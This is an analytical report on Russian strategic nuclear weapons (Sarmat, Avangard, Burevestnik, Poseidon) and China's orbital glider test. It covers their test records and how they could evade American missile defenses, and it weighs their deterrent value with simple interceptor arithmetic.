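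Such a flight would take far more range than an ordinary ICBM has. The distance from the missile base at Uzhur, in Siberia, to southern Florida is about 11,000 km by the northern route and about 29,000 km by the southern one. Hruby reports an expected range of 16,000 km and says this would allow a southern approach, but 16,000 km from Uzhur is only about as far as the South Pole. To reach Florida, a missile would have to accelerate its payload to nearly the speed of a satellite, and the flight would last more than an hour instead of about half an hour. Reaching that speed would also take more fuel, so the missile would have to carry fewer or lighter warheads.

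In May 2026 Putin raised the claimed range, saying that Sarmat could fly more than 35,000 km on a "suborbital" trajectory (TASS 2026). That would be enough for the southern route, and nonproliferation.eu reports that some analysts took it as a hint that Russia might bring the weapon down from orbit. But both of Sarmat's successful flights ended at the Kura test range in Kamchatka, about 6,000 km from the launch site, which is roughly a fifth of the distance to Florida over the South Pole. A Russian company's 2023 environmental study mentioned a possible test to nearly 15,000 km. Kristensen and colleagues suspect that the very long range has more to do with public relations than with military need.

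American satellites would detect the launch whichever way the missile went, because they pick up the heat of its engines. The southern route would therefore weaken the defense without preventing warning of an attack.

### Sarmat's record

Russia originally planned to introduce Sarmat by 2018. It has made five known attempts at a full flight test, and two succeeded.

| Date | Launch site | Result |
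|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Plesetsk | Success |
| February 2023 | Unconfirmed | Probable failure, according to American officials |
| September 2024 | Plesetsk | Explosion that wrecked the silo |
| November 2025 | Dombarovsky | Lost control and crashed near the silo |
| May 2026 | Probably Dombarovsky | Success |

Satellite images of the 2024 accident showed a large crater where the silo had been, according to Mutalov (2024), in *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM*. Russian authorities were already describing the missile as on combat duty. According to Hancock (2026), in *Sarmat Missile Held Back By Repeated Delays Despite Kremlin Boasts*, Putin said that Sarmat would be ready by the end of 2022, officials declared it ready in September 2023, and in May 2026 Moscow promised it again for the end of the year. Hancock also reports that leaked documents, which the firm Dallas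 Analytics released in July 2026, show that Russian manufacturers and agencies cut corners on the program.

Russia plans to deploy 46 Sarmat missiles, enough to fill the Voevoda silos at two bases, Uzhur and Dombarovsky. At ten warheads each, they could carry 460. The first regiment, at Uzhur, is to have six missiles. In March 2026 Kristensen and colleagues found construction well advanced at all six of its silos but saw no sign that Russia had loaded missiles into any of them.

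That may have changed by June. In November 2026 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, published an analysis of satellite images from June 6. According to Shoaib, the images show a vehicle for loading missile sections beside a silo at Uzhur, with its platform raised and empty. A second vehicle carries a red ring similar to the covers that protect missile sections on the road. The images also show a crane of a kind that Russian crews have used to install payloads on other missiles. IISS concluded that the crew may already have put a missile into the silo.

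The images do not show the missile itself, and they cannot show whether the crew installed every section, whether the missile carries nuclear warheads, or whether the regiment has begun combat duty. The headline of Militarnyi's *Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence. In the past, Russia has put ICBMs into service after three successful flights, and Sarmat has two confirmed ones. IISS also found equipment around a test silo at Dombarovsky on October 22, which could mean that Russia had just carried out a third test or was about to. The images do not prove that a launch took place, and Russian officials have not confirmed one.

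A missile that has failed in three of five flights may still have some deterrent effect, because failures are common early in a program and an American president could not count on them in a war. But Russia's retaliation planners need the missile to work, and they cannot yet be very confident that it will.

Russia is in a hurry to replace the Voevoda because the missile is wearing out. The Soviet Union built it in Ukraine, and Ukrainian engineers helped maintain it until relations collapsed in 2014. Even the youngest missiles are now more than 30 years old. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 40 remain, which can carry up to 400 warheads in total, but many of their silos may already be empty. Sarmat would preserve a large part of Russia's capacity for land-based warheads, or restore a part that Russia has already lost. According to nonproliferation.eu, most analysts see the program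 as maintaining an old capability rather than changing the balance.

### How a glider gets under the interceptors

"Hypersonic" means faster than five times the speed of sound. The warheads of ordinary ICBMs have exceeded that speed since the 1950s, so the advantages of gliders come from their low flight and ability to turn rather than their speed.

Midcourse interceptors head for the point where radars predict the warhead will be, and they can hit it only in space. They are suited to intercepting ICBM warheads, because these spend most of their flight in space, at altitudes of up to about 1,200 km, where gravity alone shapes their path.

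A glider descends soon after its rocket releases it and flies most of the way in the upper atmosphere, far below the altitude at which American midcourse interceptors work.

Flying low also hides the glider for longer from ground radars, which cannot detect objects beyond the horizon. A radar could in principle detect a warhead at an altitude of 1,200 km from about 4,000 km away, but a glider at 50 km from only about 800 km away. Putin claimed that Avangard flies at more than 20 times the speed of sound, or about 6 km per second. At that speed it would cover the last 800 km in a little over two minutes.

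Finally, the Avangard glider can change course. Putin claimed that it can move sideways by several thousand kilometers. The true figure may be lower, but even a turn of a few hundred kilometers would invalidate a prediction of its path made ten minutes earlier. The defender would also not know which city or base to protect until late in the flight.

Air resistance slows the glider, and every turn uses up more of its energy, while a warhead in space meets no resistance. CSIS's *Russia's New Nuclear Weapons* cites a technical study that found a hypersonic glider takes longer to cross intercontinental distances than a comparable ballistic missile on a flattened arc. CSIS concludes that fears of a much shorter warning time are exaggerated.

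The air also heats the glider. Hruby gives a surface temperature of about 2,000°C for hypersonic flight and considers heat the hardest problem for such weapons, because the nose, edges and internal guidance system must all survive it. At the highest speeds, the heated air forms an electrically charged layer around the glider that interferes with radio signals to and from it. The hot glider also glows brightly in infrared. According to the study that CSIS cites, existing American early warning satellites could detect a glider for most of its flight. Those satellites were not designed to guide interceptors, but the United States is now buying tracking satellites that are meant to follow such targets much more precisely.

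### Twelve gliders on old missiles

Russia tested Avangard in December 2018 on an SS-19, a Soviet ICBM that entered service in 1980. Hruby reports that it flew 6,000 km. Russia has since deployed the glider on SS-19s at Dombarovsky, where 12 are now active, according to *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026). The first of their two regiments finished rearming in December 2021 and the second reportedly did in December 2023, although Kristensen and colleagues saw construction still under way there in March 2026.

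Russia has few Avangard gliders because it has few suitable rockets. It no longer makes the SS-19, and it plans to replace the remaining ones with Sarmat, which could also carry Avangard. Some reports suggest that one Sarmat could carry several gliders. Until Sarmat works reliably, Russia has no new heavy missile to carry more gliders, and its existing ones depend on boosters designed more than 40 years ago.

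Each Avangard also replaces six ordinary warheads, the number an SS-19 used to carry. The table shows when that trade is worthwhile. It assumes that every missile works, that the defense faces only these missiles, that there are no decoys, and that nothing can stop a glider. The defense again fires four interceptors at each ordinary warhead, and each interceptor works half the time.

| Missiles launched | American interceptors | Arrivals with six ordinary warheads each | Arrivals with one glider each |
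|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44 | 62 | 12 |
| 12 | 200 | 25 | 12 |
| 12 | 400 | 4.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 44 | 0.4 | 1 |

Against today's defense, the 12 missiles would do about five times as much damage with their old warheads as with the gliders. The gliders would do more damage only if the United States had more than about 250 interceptors available for these missiles alone, or if a first strike destroyed nearly all of the missiles. Decoys would increase the old warheads' advantage, and so would the rest of the Russian arsenal, which would use up most of the interceptors.

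### China's flight around the world

In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable glider that summer, which flew around the globe through space before descending toward its target. According to the newspaper's sources, it missed by about two dozen miles. General John Hyten, then the second-ranking American military officer, gave a similar account to CBS News the next month. The Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power dated the flight to July 27, 2021, and said that the vehicle had traveled about 40,000 km, roughly the Earth's circumference, in more than 100 minutes. The Financial Times also reported that China had conducted a second test in August.

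China's foreign ministry denied that the 2021 orbital test involved a missile. A spokesman called it a routine test of a spacecraft, meant to check technology for reusing such vehicles and making space travel cheaper. He may have meant a different flight. He said the test took place in July, and a Chinese state company had announced the flight of a reusable vehicle on July 16, eleven days before the flight the Pentagon describes. Outside observers cannot easily tell which account is right, because a spaceplane and an orbital weapon return to Earth in much the same way. The American account is more detailed and several officials have repeated it publicly, but the United States has not released the tracking data.

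If that account is right, China tested a form of fractional orbital bombardment, which means placing a weapon in orbit and bringing it down before it completes a circuit. An ICBM's warhead follows a high arc to its target, so defenders can predict from its path where it will land. A weapon in orbit stays much lower, perhaps 150 or 200 km up, and its target could be any point along its track until a braking rocket slows it down. It can also take the longer route around the Earth and approach the United States from the south.

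In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union deployed missiles that could send a warhead into orbit on its way to the target. According to FPRI's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), they would have flown over Antarctica to avoid the American early warning radars, which faced north. Reaching orbit took so much energy that each missile carried a much smaller warhead than its ordinary version, and it was also less accurate. American satellites that could detect launches anywhere in the Soviet Union soon made the southern route less of a surprise, and Moscow retired the system in the early 1980s. FPRI says Putin has revived the idea with Sarmat, but this is an interpretation of his claims about the missile's range, and Russia has not demonstrated an orbital flight.

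Unlike the Soviet vehicle, the Chinese one glided at the end of its flight. A glider can correct some of the errors from the orbital part of the flight and reach targets to either side of its track. It would also pass below the midcourse interceptors on its way down. An orbital glider could thus avoid both the northern radars and the interceptors, though it would carry a smaller payload and take longer to arrive. A miss of two dozen miles would make even a large nuclear warhead useless against a silo or a command post, but this was an early test, and accuracy usually improves.

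There is no public evidence that China has deployed the system. In May 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that neither China nor Russia had any fractional orbital weapons, but that by 2035 China could have 60 and Russia 12. Sixty would be a small part of the Chinese force expected by then, but enough to make the United States watch for missiles coming from the south.

### What evasion is worth

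Russia did not need Sarmat or Avangard to get past American missile defenses in 2018, and it does not need them now. Its existing missiles carry about 1,600 deployed warheads. If a first strike destroyed 95 percent of them, about 80 would be left. The 44 American interceptors could engage 11 of those, and the other 69 would arrive unopposed, even without decoys. Putin said in the 2018 speech that all Russian ICBMs already carried "highly effective but modestly priced systems to overcome missile defence".

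American officials from both parties drew the same conclusion. CSIS quotes a report that James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary, thought Russia was wasting its money. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated an arms treaty with Moscow under Obama, said the new weapons would only "make the rubble bounce". CSIS suggests the weapons could also benefit Russia by making Washington less confident in its defenses and so less inclined to strike first. That effect would be small today, since no American president has reason to believe that 44 interceptors could stop the missiles Russia had left after an American first strike.

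A much larger midcourse defense would change the calculation. With 400 interceptors, including those on Aegis ships, the United States could fire four at each of 100 warheads. An intact Russian force would still overwhelm it easily. But if a first strike left Russia with 80 warheads and no decoys, the defense could engage them all, and on average only about five would get through. Each surviving glider would then add one more warhead to those that got through, and each missile with good decoys would draw interceptors away from real warheads. Putin described this future in 2018, and the new weapons make much more sense as insurance against it than as a response to the defenses that existed then.

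Gliders offer no protection from space-based interceptors, which would attack the rocket before it had released anything. Russia would lose one Avangard if an SS-19 were hit and as many as ten warheads if a Sarmat were hit. An orbital weapon is exposed for longer than an ordinary warhead because its rocket has to burn until it is close to orbital speed. Russia's best protection against these interceptors is to launch many missiles together. The system that CBO estimated would cost $1.2 trillion could engage about ten missiles launched at the same time, less than a quarter of a full force of 46 Sarmats. A short boost phase, if Sarmat really has one, would also help.

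These calculations leave out a more basic weakness. Sarmat and Avangard sit in silos whose positions the United States knows. The full plan has 58 silos, 46 for Sarmat and 12 for Avangard. If the United States aimed two warheads at each silo, and each warhead had a 90 percent chance of destroying its target, fewer than one missile would survive on average. If one American warhead in ten also failed to arrive, about two would survive. One of them would probably be a Sarmat, and a single Sarmat could still land a few warheads despite today's defense, but that is a very weak basis for a second strike.

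Russia could avoid this by launching the missiles on warning. Almost all of them would then get off the ground, and 46 working Sarmats with four decoys each would get about 390 of their 460 warheads past 400 interceptors. The two weapons are therefore much more useful to Russia if it is willing to fire within minutes of an alarm, which risks a launch by mistake. China would face the same choice if it put its orbital weapon in silos.

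The alternative is to put evasive weapons on missiles that can hide. Russia's mobile missiles and submarines are harder to destroy on the ground or in port than its silos, at least once they have dispersed, and gliders and decoys help most when only a few missiles survive. Kristensen and colleagues describe several Russian projects along these lines. One is the Yars-M, a relative of Russia's main mobile ICBM. Its warheads would each have their own engine and would separate earlier in flight, giving an interceptor less time to destroy them all together. Russian industry documents also name two newer gliders, Gradient-RV and Anchar-RV, which could go on modern ICBMs. Little is known about what they can do, and the commander of Russia's missile forces did not mention any of these projects in his annual interviews in 2024 or 2025.

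## Burevestnik and Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered weapons

Sarmat and Avangard leave the ground on large rockets, which interceptors in space could attack while the engines burn. Two other weapons from Putin's March 2018 speech, Burevestnik and Poseidon, would not need such rockets to reach the United States. Each gets its range from a small nuclear reactor. Burevestnik (Russian for "storm petrel"; NATO calls it Skyfall) is a cruise missile, similar to a pilotless jet aircraft, that would fly to the United States close to the ground. Poseidon is an underwater vehicle at least 20 meters long that a submarine would release to cross an ocean and explode near an enemy coast. Neither enters space, so a defense against ballistic missiles cannot stop them, however large it becomes.

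### A jet engine heated by a reactor

An ordinary jet engine compresses air, heats it by burning fuel, and lets it rush out the back through a turbine that drives the compressor. In a nuclear jet engine, a reactor supplies the heat.

Russia has not published Burevestnik's design, so two MIT engineers inferred its performance from Russian publicity videos. In *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile*, Hecla and Kemp (2026) measured the missile against objects of known size in the factory, such as a fire extinguisher and a pallet jack. They found it to be about 9.5 meters long with a wingspan of 5.6 meters, and estimated its mass at 3.3 tonnes, give or take 0.8. They then calculated its drag, the thrust needed to overcome it, and the heat needed to produce that thrust, about 4.3 megawatts in level flight. They think air most likely flows straight through the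 reactor core, in channels a few millimeters wide.

At that power, a 15-hour flight would use up about three grams of uranium. Getting the same heat from kerosene would take more than five tonnes, which is more than the whole missile weighs. Burevestnik's range therefore depends on how long the missile keeps working. Radiation weakens the engine and damages the electronics, and the lubricants eventually run out. Hecla and Kemp expect the missile to last for tens to hundreds of hours. In a hundred hours at the speed of an airliner, it would fly more than twice around the Earth.

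With that much range, the missile can take almost any route. An ordinary cruise missile burns fuel quickly in the dense air near the ground, which limits how far it can fly low and how many detours it can make. Burevestnik could stay low the whole way, fly around known radars and approach the United States from the south.

Burevestnik would be much slower than an ICBM, which takes about half an hour to reach its target. At 930 km per hour, a direct flight of 8,000 km from northern Russia would take nearly nine hours, and a 20,000 km indirect route would take more than 21.

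The reactor would also leave radioactivity along its path. Neutrons escaping from it make some of the surrounding air radioactive, and Hecla and Kemp estimate at least 5 terabecquerels (5 trillion decays per second) for every megawatt-hour, or more than 300 for a 15-hour flight. Nearly all of this is argon-41, which loses half its radioactivity every 1.8 hours and is almost gone after a day. The estimate leaves out material that leaks from the fuel or wears off the core, some of which would stay radioactive much longer. A sealed reactor would keep the air away from the fuel, but it would need a heat exchanger. The exchanger adds weight and can fail in flight, according to Scientific American's *Here's How a Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile Works*.

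### What the Americans abandoned

The United States worked on a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Project Pluto, from 1957 to 1964. The missile was designed to fly at treetop height at three and a half times the speed of sound, dropping nuclear weapons on one target after another. In 1964, engineers in Nevada ran a reactor for it on a railroad car for five minutes at 513 megawatts, according to Central Florida Public Media's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026).

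Burevestnik probably works differently from Pluto, though many observers assumed it was a copy. Pluto had a ramjet, an engine with no compressor that uses the missile's speed to compress incoming air. Burevestnik's long wings and blunt body suit flight below the speed of sound, where a ramjet is very inefficient. Hecla and Kemp calculate that a ramjet-powered Burevestnik would need more than 50 megawatts, far more than any known air-cooled reactor small enough to fit in the missile could supply. They see a closer precedent in a planned nuclear version of the American Snark cruise missile, which was meant to fly for up to 200 hours at nine-tenths of the speed of sound.

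Experts give different reasons for Pluto's cancellation. CSIS's *Russia's Nuclear-Powered Burevestnik Missile* cites unsolved safety and environmental problems, while Hecla and Kemp say the technology was sound but Congress saw no clear military purpose for it. By then, the United States had ICBMs that could reach the Soviet Union much faster without scattering radioactive material on the way.

### Burevestnik's tests

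Burevestnik's early record was poor. Hecla and Kemp cite reports from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, that more than a dozen launches failed before 2020, although American intelligence described at least two of them as partial successes.

On August 8, 2019, an explosion at the Nyonoksa test site, on the White Sea, killed at least five employees of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, who were recovering a Burevestnik prototype. Sensors in Norway detected the shock. Russia's weather service reported short-lived products of nuclear fission in the air over the nearby city of Severodvinsk, and later deleted the statement. Over the next week, Russia switched off monitoring stations that lay along the plume's expected path and belonged to the international network for detecting nuclear tests. Doctors told reporters that the injured workers were contaminated with cesium-137,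 another fission product.

Short-lived fission products are strong evidence of a recent chain reaction because they soon decay. Hecla and Kemp conclude that the prototype contained a reactor and that an uncontrolled chain reaction began during the recovery. Hecla told NPR that the reactor may have restarted as the crew hauled it up from the seabed.

Russia continued the program after the accident. In August 2021, Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute and his colleagues found signs of a coming test in radar images of the launch site on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago (Lewis, *Russia Resumes Burevestnik Testing*, 2021). Putin announced a successful test in October 2023 (Associated Press, *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says*, 2023), but Russia released no footage or technical data. The site was busy again in August and September 2025, and Lewis thought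 some tests in that period might have failed (The Nightly, *Vladimir Putin says Russia now has nuclear-powered missile*).

The most important test took place on October 21, 2025. Five days later General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, told Putin that Burevestnik had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours on nuclear power. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia announces successful test of Burevestnik intercontinental nuclear missile* (2025) noted that Gerasimov did not give the exact route. Norway confirmed the launch, and its officials later said that the missile had flown "significantly longer than before", but they did not confirm the distance, duration or power source.

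Russia's figures imply an average speed of about 930 km per hour, close to the speed that Hecla and Kemp had worked out from the launch video. This is weak support for the claim, since Russia supplied both the video and the figures. The duration matters more, because a missile of this size could not carry enough kerosene for 15 hours. If the claim is even roughly right, the reactor must have powered most of the flight, which would make the missile the first aircraft ever to fly on nuclear power.

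The Barents Observer, a Norwegian news site, reported that Norway measured no radiation after the flight. This is weak evidence against a working reactor, because argon-41 would mostly have decayed before the wind carried it several hundred kilometers. But it suggests that the reactor did not leak large amounts of longer-lived material toward Norway.

In May 2026 Putin said that Burevestnik and Poseidon were in the "final stages" of development, according to OPB's *Putin hails Russia's test launch of a new ballistic missile* (2026). Nilsen (2026) reported in *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* that both of Russia's Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles in flight, had arrived on Novaya Zemlya in August, with ships in position and airspace closed nearby. These are the usual preparations for a test, but neither Russia nor a Western government appears to have announced a flight in 2026.

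Russia has not deployed Burevestnik. After the 2025 flight, Putin said that substantial work remained and told the armed forces to work out how they might use the missile and to start preparing bases. In 2024 the satellite imagery analyst Decker Eveleth found a possible launch site beside a warhead storage facility at Vologda, north of Moscow, according to the Arms Control Association. Russian state media have suggested launching the missile from modified versions of existing truck-mounted launchers.

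### Can air defenses stop Burevestnik?

Putin has called Burevestnik invincible. Lewis and Hecla both doubt that it would have much military use, and Hecla told NPR that there was no reason to think it would be much harder to shoot down than other cruise missiles. Air defenses have shot down many of those in Ukraine, Israel and the Red Sea. Burevestnik flies no faster than ordinary cruise missiles, has no obvious stealth features beyond theirs, and is large.

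But the defender has to detect it first. According to CSIS, a radar on the ground can typically detect a missile flying so low at a distance of about 40 km. At Burevestnik's speed, the missile would reach the radar about two and a half minutes later.

Protecting a base or a city this way is practical, but protecting a whole country is much harder. The coasts and land borders of the contiguous United States run for about 17,500 km, so a single ring would need roughly 220 such radars. Radar aircraft can detect low-flying missiles from perhaps 400 km away, so about 22 could cover the same perimeter. Keeping 22 in the air around the clock, however, would require several more aircraft to relieve each one.

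The United States would probably have some warning, because Burevestnik takes off with rocket boosters that Hecla and Kemp think infrared satellites might detect. It would then have nine hours or more to put fighters and radar aircraft in the air, though it would not know where the missile was heading. A nuclear war would make the search much harder, because the first missiles to land could destroy airfields and radars long before Burevestnik arrived.

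In peacetime, a few Burevestniks would have a fair chance of getting through today's thin American coverage. Their chances would be worse against an alert defense with many radar aircraft, but would improve if ballistic missiles had already destroyed much of that defense. Golden Dome might improve the coverage, since Trump's 2025 order also included protection against cruise missiles.

### Poseidon and its submarines

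Poseidon's reactor drives it through the water without needing air, so it can stay deep for the whole journey. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, gives a reported range of 10,000 km and a maximum depth of 1,000 meters. 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Russian newspaper Izvestia, puts its speed at 60 to 70 knots, or 110 to 130 km per hour. Nobody outside Russia has publicly confirmed these figures.

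At the claimed speed, Poseidon would outrun any submarine or surface ship. A Russian expert told Izvestia that only certain torpedoes could catch it, and only with great luck. But moving that fast underwater makes a lot of noise, which would help a defender locate it. Poseidon would be harder to hear at lower speeds, but it would take about 11 days to cross 10,000 km at 20 knots, compared with three to four days at 60 to 70 knots.

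Russian descriptions of Poseidon often include a radioactive tsunami that would sweep the enemy's coast. A tsunami travels far because an earthquake moves a huge area of seabed at once, whereas the waves from an explosion weaken much faster with distance. A large warhead detonated in or near a harbor would still destroy the port and contaminate the area around it, which is enough for a retaliatory weapon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also lists aircraft carriers and coastal fortifications among the possible targets, and says that Poseidon can carry a conventional warhead.

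On October 29, 2025, Putin announced that Poseidon had passed a test. He said a submarine had released the vehicle, which then started its reactor for the first time and ran on it for a while, but he gave no distance, speed or depth. Norway observed Burevestnik's flight from a distance, but the public evidence for the Poseidon test is mostly Putin's account. A short run would show that the reactor can start underwater, which is an important step, but not that Poseidon can navigate across an ocean.

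Poseidon needs a submarine to carry it. The Belgorod, a modified research submarine, has carried it for tests. The first submarine designed for regular service with Poseidon is the Khabarovsk, which can reportedly hold six. Construction began in July 2014, and the navy expected to receive the submarine in 2020. The shipyard launched it on November 1, 2025.

Russian military blogs reported that the Khabarovsk first went to sea on August 17, 2026, for trials in the White Sea. The Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies, a Moscow think tank, also reported its departure, according to BlackSeaNews' *Росія добудувала субмарину «Хабаровськ», яку планують озброїти ядерними «посейдонами»*. Neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage when Nilsen wrote about it the next day. In October Izvestia's experts expected the navy to receive the submarine within one or two years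 and the first Poseidons to go on patrol before 2030.

Russia plans at least three submarines of this class. Work on the second, the Orenburg, began in 2025, but Nilsen could not establish whether work on the third had begun. Since submarines spend much of their time in port or under repair, Russia might have only one at sea at a time, even with three.

### Slow retaliation

Arriving late is not a serious weakness in a second-strike weapon. An American president who expects to lose New York four days after attacking Russia is deterred almost as much as one who expects to lose it in half an hour. The delay does give the defender time to search for the weapon and to evacuate some people from the likely target cities.

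The slow speed of Burevestnik and Poseidon is a disadvantage in fighting a war. By the time either weapon reached an American missile field, airfield or naval base, the missiles could have been launched and the bombers and ships could have left. Slow weapons also make a war harder to end. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire on the second day, Russia would have to contact every Poseidon already on its way, which would be difficult because radio waves barely penetrate seawater.

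Hecla and Kemp do not rule out a first-strike role for Burevestnik. If it could approach undetected and arrive at a planned time, it might hit a command center without the warning that an ICBM gives. But it takes most of a day to arrive, and satellites may see it take off, so it is a poor choice for a surprise attack on hundreds of targets.

A retaliatory weapon must also survive the first strike, and Burevestnik's reactor doesn't help it do that. Burevestniks at a fixed site like Vologda would be at least as easy to destroy as missiles in silos. On trucks, they could hide as Russia's mobile ICBMs do. Hecla and Kemp suggest that Russia could also launch them early in a crisis and let them circle until it decided whether to attack. Unlike a bomber, though, a Burevestnik launched on a false alarm would probably have to crash with its reactor on board. The United States might also mistake the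 launch for the start of a war.

Poseidon's survival depends on its submarine. An American attack submarine that managed to follow the Khabarovsk out of port could destroy all six Poseidons at once. Izvestia's experts say that Poseidon could instead wait in the ocean by itself and set out when it received a signal. That would protect it from an attack on the submarine, but Russia would have to leave a nuclear warhead unattended and find a reliable way to send the order.

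The Khabarovsk could have carried ballistic missiles instead. Its hull comes from the Borei class, whose submarines carry 16 of them. Suppose each missile carries four warheads and no decoys, and the American defense faces only that submarine's missiles. The defense again fires four interceptors at each warhead, and each interceptor works half the time. The table also assumes that both submarines survive, all their weapons work and nothing stops a Poseidon.

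| American interceptors | Arrivals from one Borei | Arrivals from one Khabarovsk |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 54 | 6 |
| 200 | 17 | 6 |
| 400 | 4 | 6 |

Against the present American defense, a Borei submarine delivers nine times as many warheads as the Khabarovsk, which carries Poseidon. The Khabarovsk would deliver more only if the United States could use about 250 or more interceptors against a single Borei's missiles, and decoys on those missiles would raise that number. A large layer of interceptors in space would also favor Poseidon.

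### Insurance, bargaining chip or prestige project

The best military argument for Burevestnik and Poseidon is therefore that American defenses may become much better. In September 2025, a month before the tests, Putin said that space-based interceptors "could nullify our efforts to maintain the status quo" in long-range weapons. In August 2026, Igor Korotchenko, the editor of a Russian defense magazine, similarly argued that Golden Dome was mainly meant to intercept weapons from low orbit, so Russia was testing one that flew low (Мулько, 2026, *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса*).

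Hecla and Kemp agree that Burevestnik may be a hedge against future defenses, but they see no sign that Russia is about to lose its ability to retaliate. Russia's bombers and submarines can already launch ordinary cruise missiles that fly low and approach from unexpected directions. Burevestnik would have a longer range and more possible routes, a modest gain for such an expensive and dangerous weapon. Poseidon is better insurance because it would remain effective even if both air and missile defenses improved. The United States would have to develop a separate underwater defense against it.

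Other analysts think the weapons are mainly for influencing Washington. CSIS points to the timing of the Burevestnik test in October 2025. The United States was then considering giving Ukraine Tomahawk cruise missiles, which could strike deep inside Russia. Putin had also offered to keep observing the limits in New START, the last treaty on Russian and American long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. The treaty's definitions did not cover Burevestnik. CSIS argues that a dramatic test could discourage the Tomahawk transfer and make Russia seem able to expand its forces if the United States turned down the offer.

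Work on the Khabarovsk began in 2014, and Russian media date the Burevestnik program to 2001. Both programs were under way long before anyone proposed Golden Dome or discussed Tomahawks for Ukraine, so those events can explain why Putin publicized a test but not why Russia built the weapon.

Prestige and institutional interests might explain that persistence better. Hecla and Kemp place the two weapons in a tradition of nuclear showpieces that goes back to the Tsar Bomba, the huge hydrogen bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. Hecla also speculates that someone in the nuclear industry may have won Putin over, or that the reactor is a step toward surveillance drones that stay in the air for weeks. *The Curtain Falls on Putin's Nuclear Theater* treats both weapons as theater and quotes the Russian arms expert Pavel Podvig calling Burevestnik "not a very effective weapon".

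Russia could want these weapons as insurance and also use them to impress voters and bargain with. The number it eventually deploys will be better evidence of its motives than its announcements, because a handful would be enough for prestige or bargaining, while serious insurance would require enough for some to survive a first strike.

### Whether the United States should respond

President Trump dismissed Burevestnik's range, saying an American nuclear submarine was already close to Russia's shores. He also announced that the United States would resume nuclear weapons testing, which CSIS describes as a response to the flight.

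Ajay Kothari wants the United States to develop nuclear propulsion too. In a Washington Examiner column, published in Russian as ИноСМИ's *В США признали* (2026), he argued that American analysts were wrong to dismiss Burevestnik, that it could probably get past Golden Dome, and that deterrence required parity with it. He also thought the technology could give military aircraft nearly unlimited range, and that engineers could make it safer. He claimed the missile could circle the Earth 100 times, which would take about six months, much longer than the tens to hundreds of hours of flight that Hecla and Kemp expect.

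Kothari's case for research into aircraft is stronger than his case for parity. Copying Burevestnik would not protect the United States from it, and American submarines can already retaliate against Russia in far less time. CSIS concludes that the missile does not change the balance between the two countries. An American version would also need a test range where a reactor could crash safely, and finding one would be politically difficult.

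Hecla and Kemp worry that Burevestnik could start a wider race to build nuclear-powered aircraft. Most of the recent research on uncrewed ones comes from China, although all the papers published since 2018 report only computer studies. Hecla and Kemp are more immediately concerned about Burevestnik's tests. Another crash could spread radioactive material, and a neighboring country might shoot down a test missile to protect its people, which Russia could treat as an attack.

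Better radar and aircraft coverage against low-flying missiles would be a more useful American response to Burevestnik than building a similar weapon. It would also help against the ordinary cruise missiles that Russia already has in service, so the money would not be wasted if Burevestnik never entered service.

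## Russian doctrine, warhead uploading and anti-satellite weapons

If the United States attacked Russia this year, Burevestnik and Poseidon would probably play no part in the retaliation. Russia would depend on truck-mounted missiles, submarines, and the systems that detect an attack and transmit the order to fire. It can make this existing force more effective by loading more warheads onto its missiles or by attacking the satellites that an American missile defense needs.

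### The force that would retaliate

Russia's main mobile missile is the Yars, a solid-fuel ICBM. Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian arms, counts 180 truck-mounted Yars on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), along with 18 older Topol-M missiles that carry one warhead each. Kristensen and colleagues say a Yars carries up to three warheads, while Podvig says four. According to The Insider, Western analysts think it could carry six, although Russia typically deployed it with three or four under New START.

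Russia also has 13 ballistic missile submarines with 16 missiles each. Kristensen and colleagues assume that two are under repair at any time and that the others carry about 704 warheads, or four per missile. On October 28, 2026, a Borei submarine of the Pacific Fleet fired a Bulava missile from underwater in the Sea of Okhotsk, and the defense ministry reported that its warheads reached the target area. Such launches from the Pacific are rare, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces.

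The bombers are in worse shape. Kristensen and colleagues count seven Tu-95s destroyed in a Ukrainian drone attack on June 1, 2025, while Podvig cites an estimate of about ten. Russia has since kept most of the remaining Tu-95s at one base in the Far East.

Even without the bombers, the force could survive a lot of damage. Suppose Russia disperses its missiles and submarines in a crisis, and an American attack then destroys nine-tenths of the mobile missiles and all but two Borei submarines. With four warheads on each Yars and Bulava, about 200 warheads would be left. If the United States had 400 interceptors and fired four at each warhead it targeted, and each interceptor had a 50 percent chance of success, about 108 warheads would get through, even if Russia used no decoys. A surprise attack like the one Lieber and Press modeled could leave far fewer.

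### Radars and satellites

Russia could protect its missiles from a surprise attack by launching on warning, but only if it detected the attack in time. It relies mostly on ground radars to detect an attack. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning* lists these radars at ten sites in Russia and one in Belarus. A radar that first detects an ICBM warhead 4,000 km away gives about ten minutes' warning, since the warhead travels roughly 400 km a minute.

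In May 2024, Ukrainian drones hit this network's site at Armavir, in southern Russia, and apparently damaged both radars there. Podvig still did not know whether they were working again when he published *Russian early-warning radar network in 2026* in August 2026.

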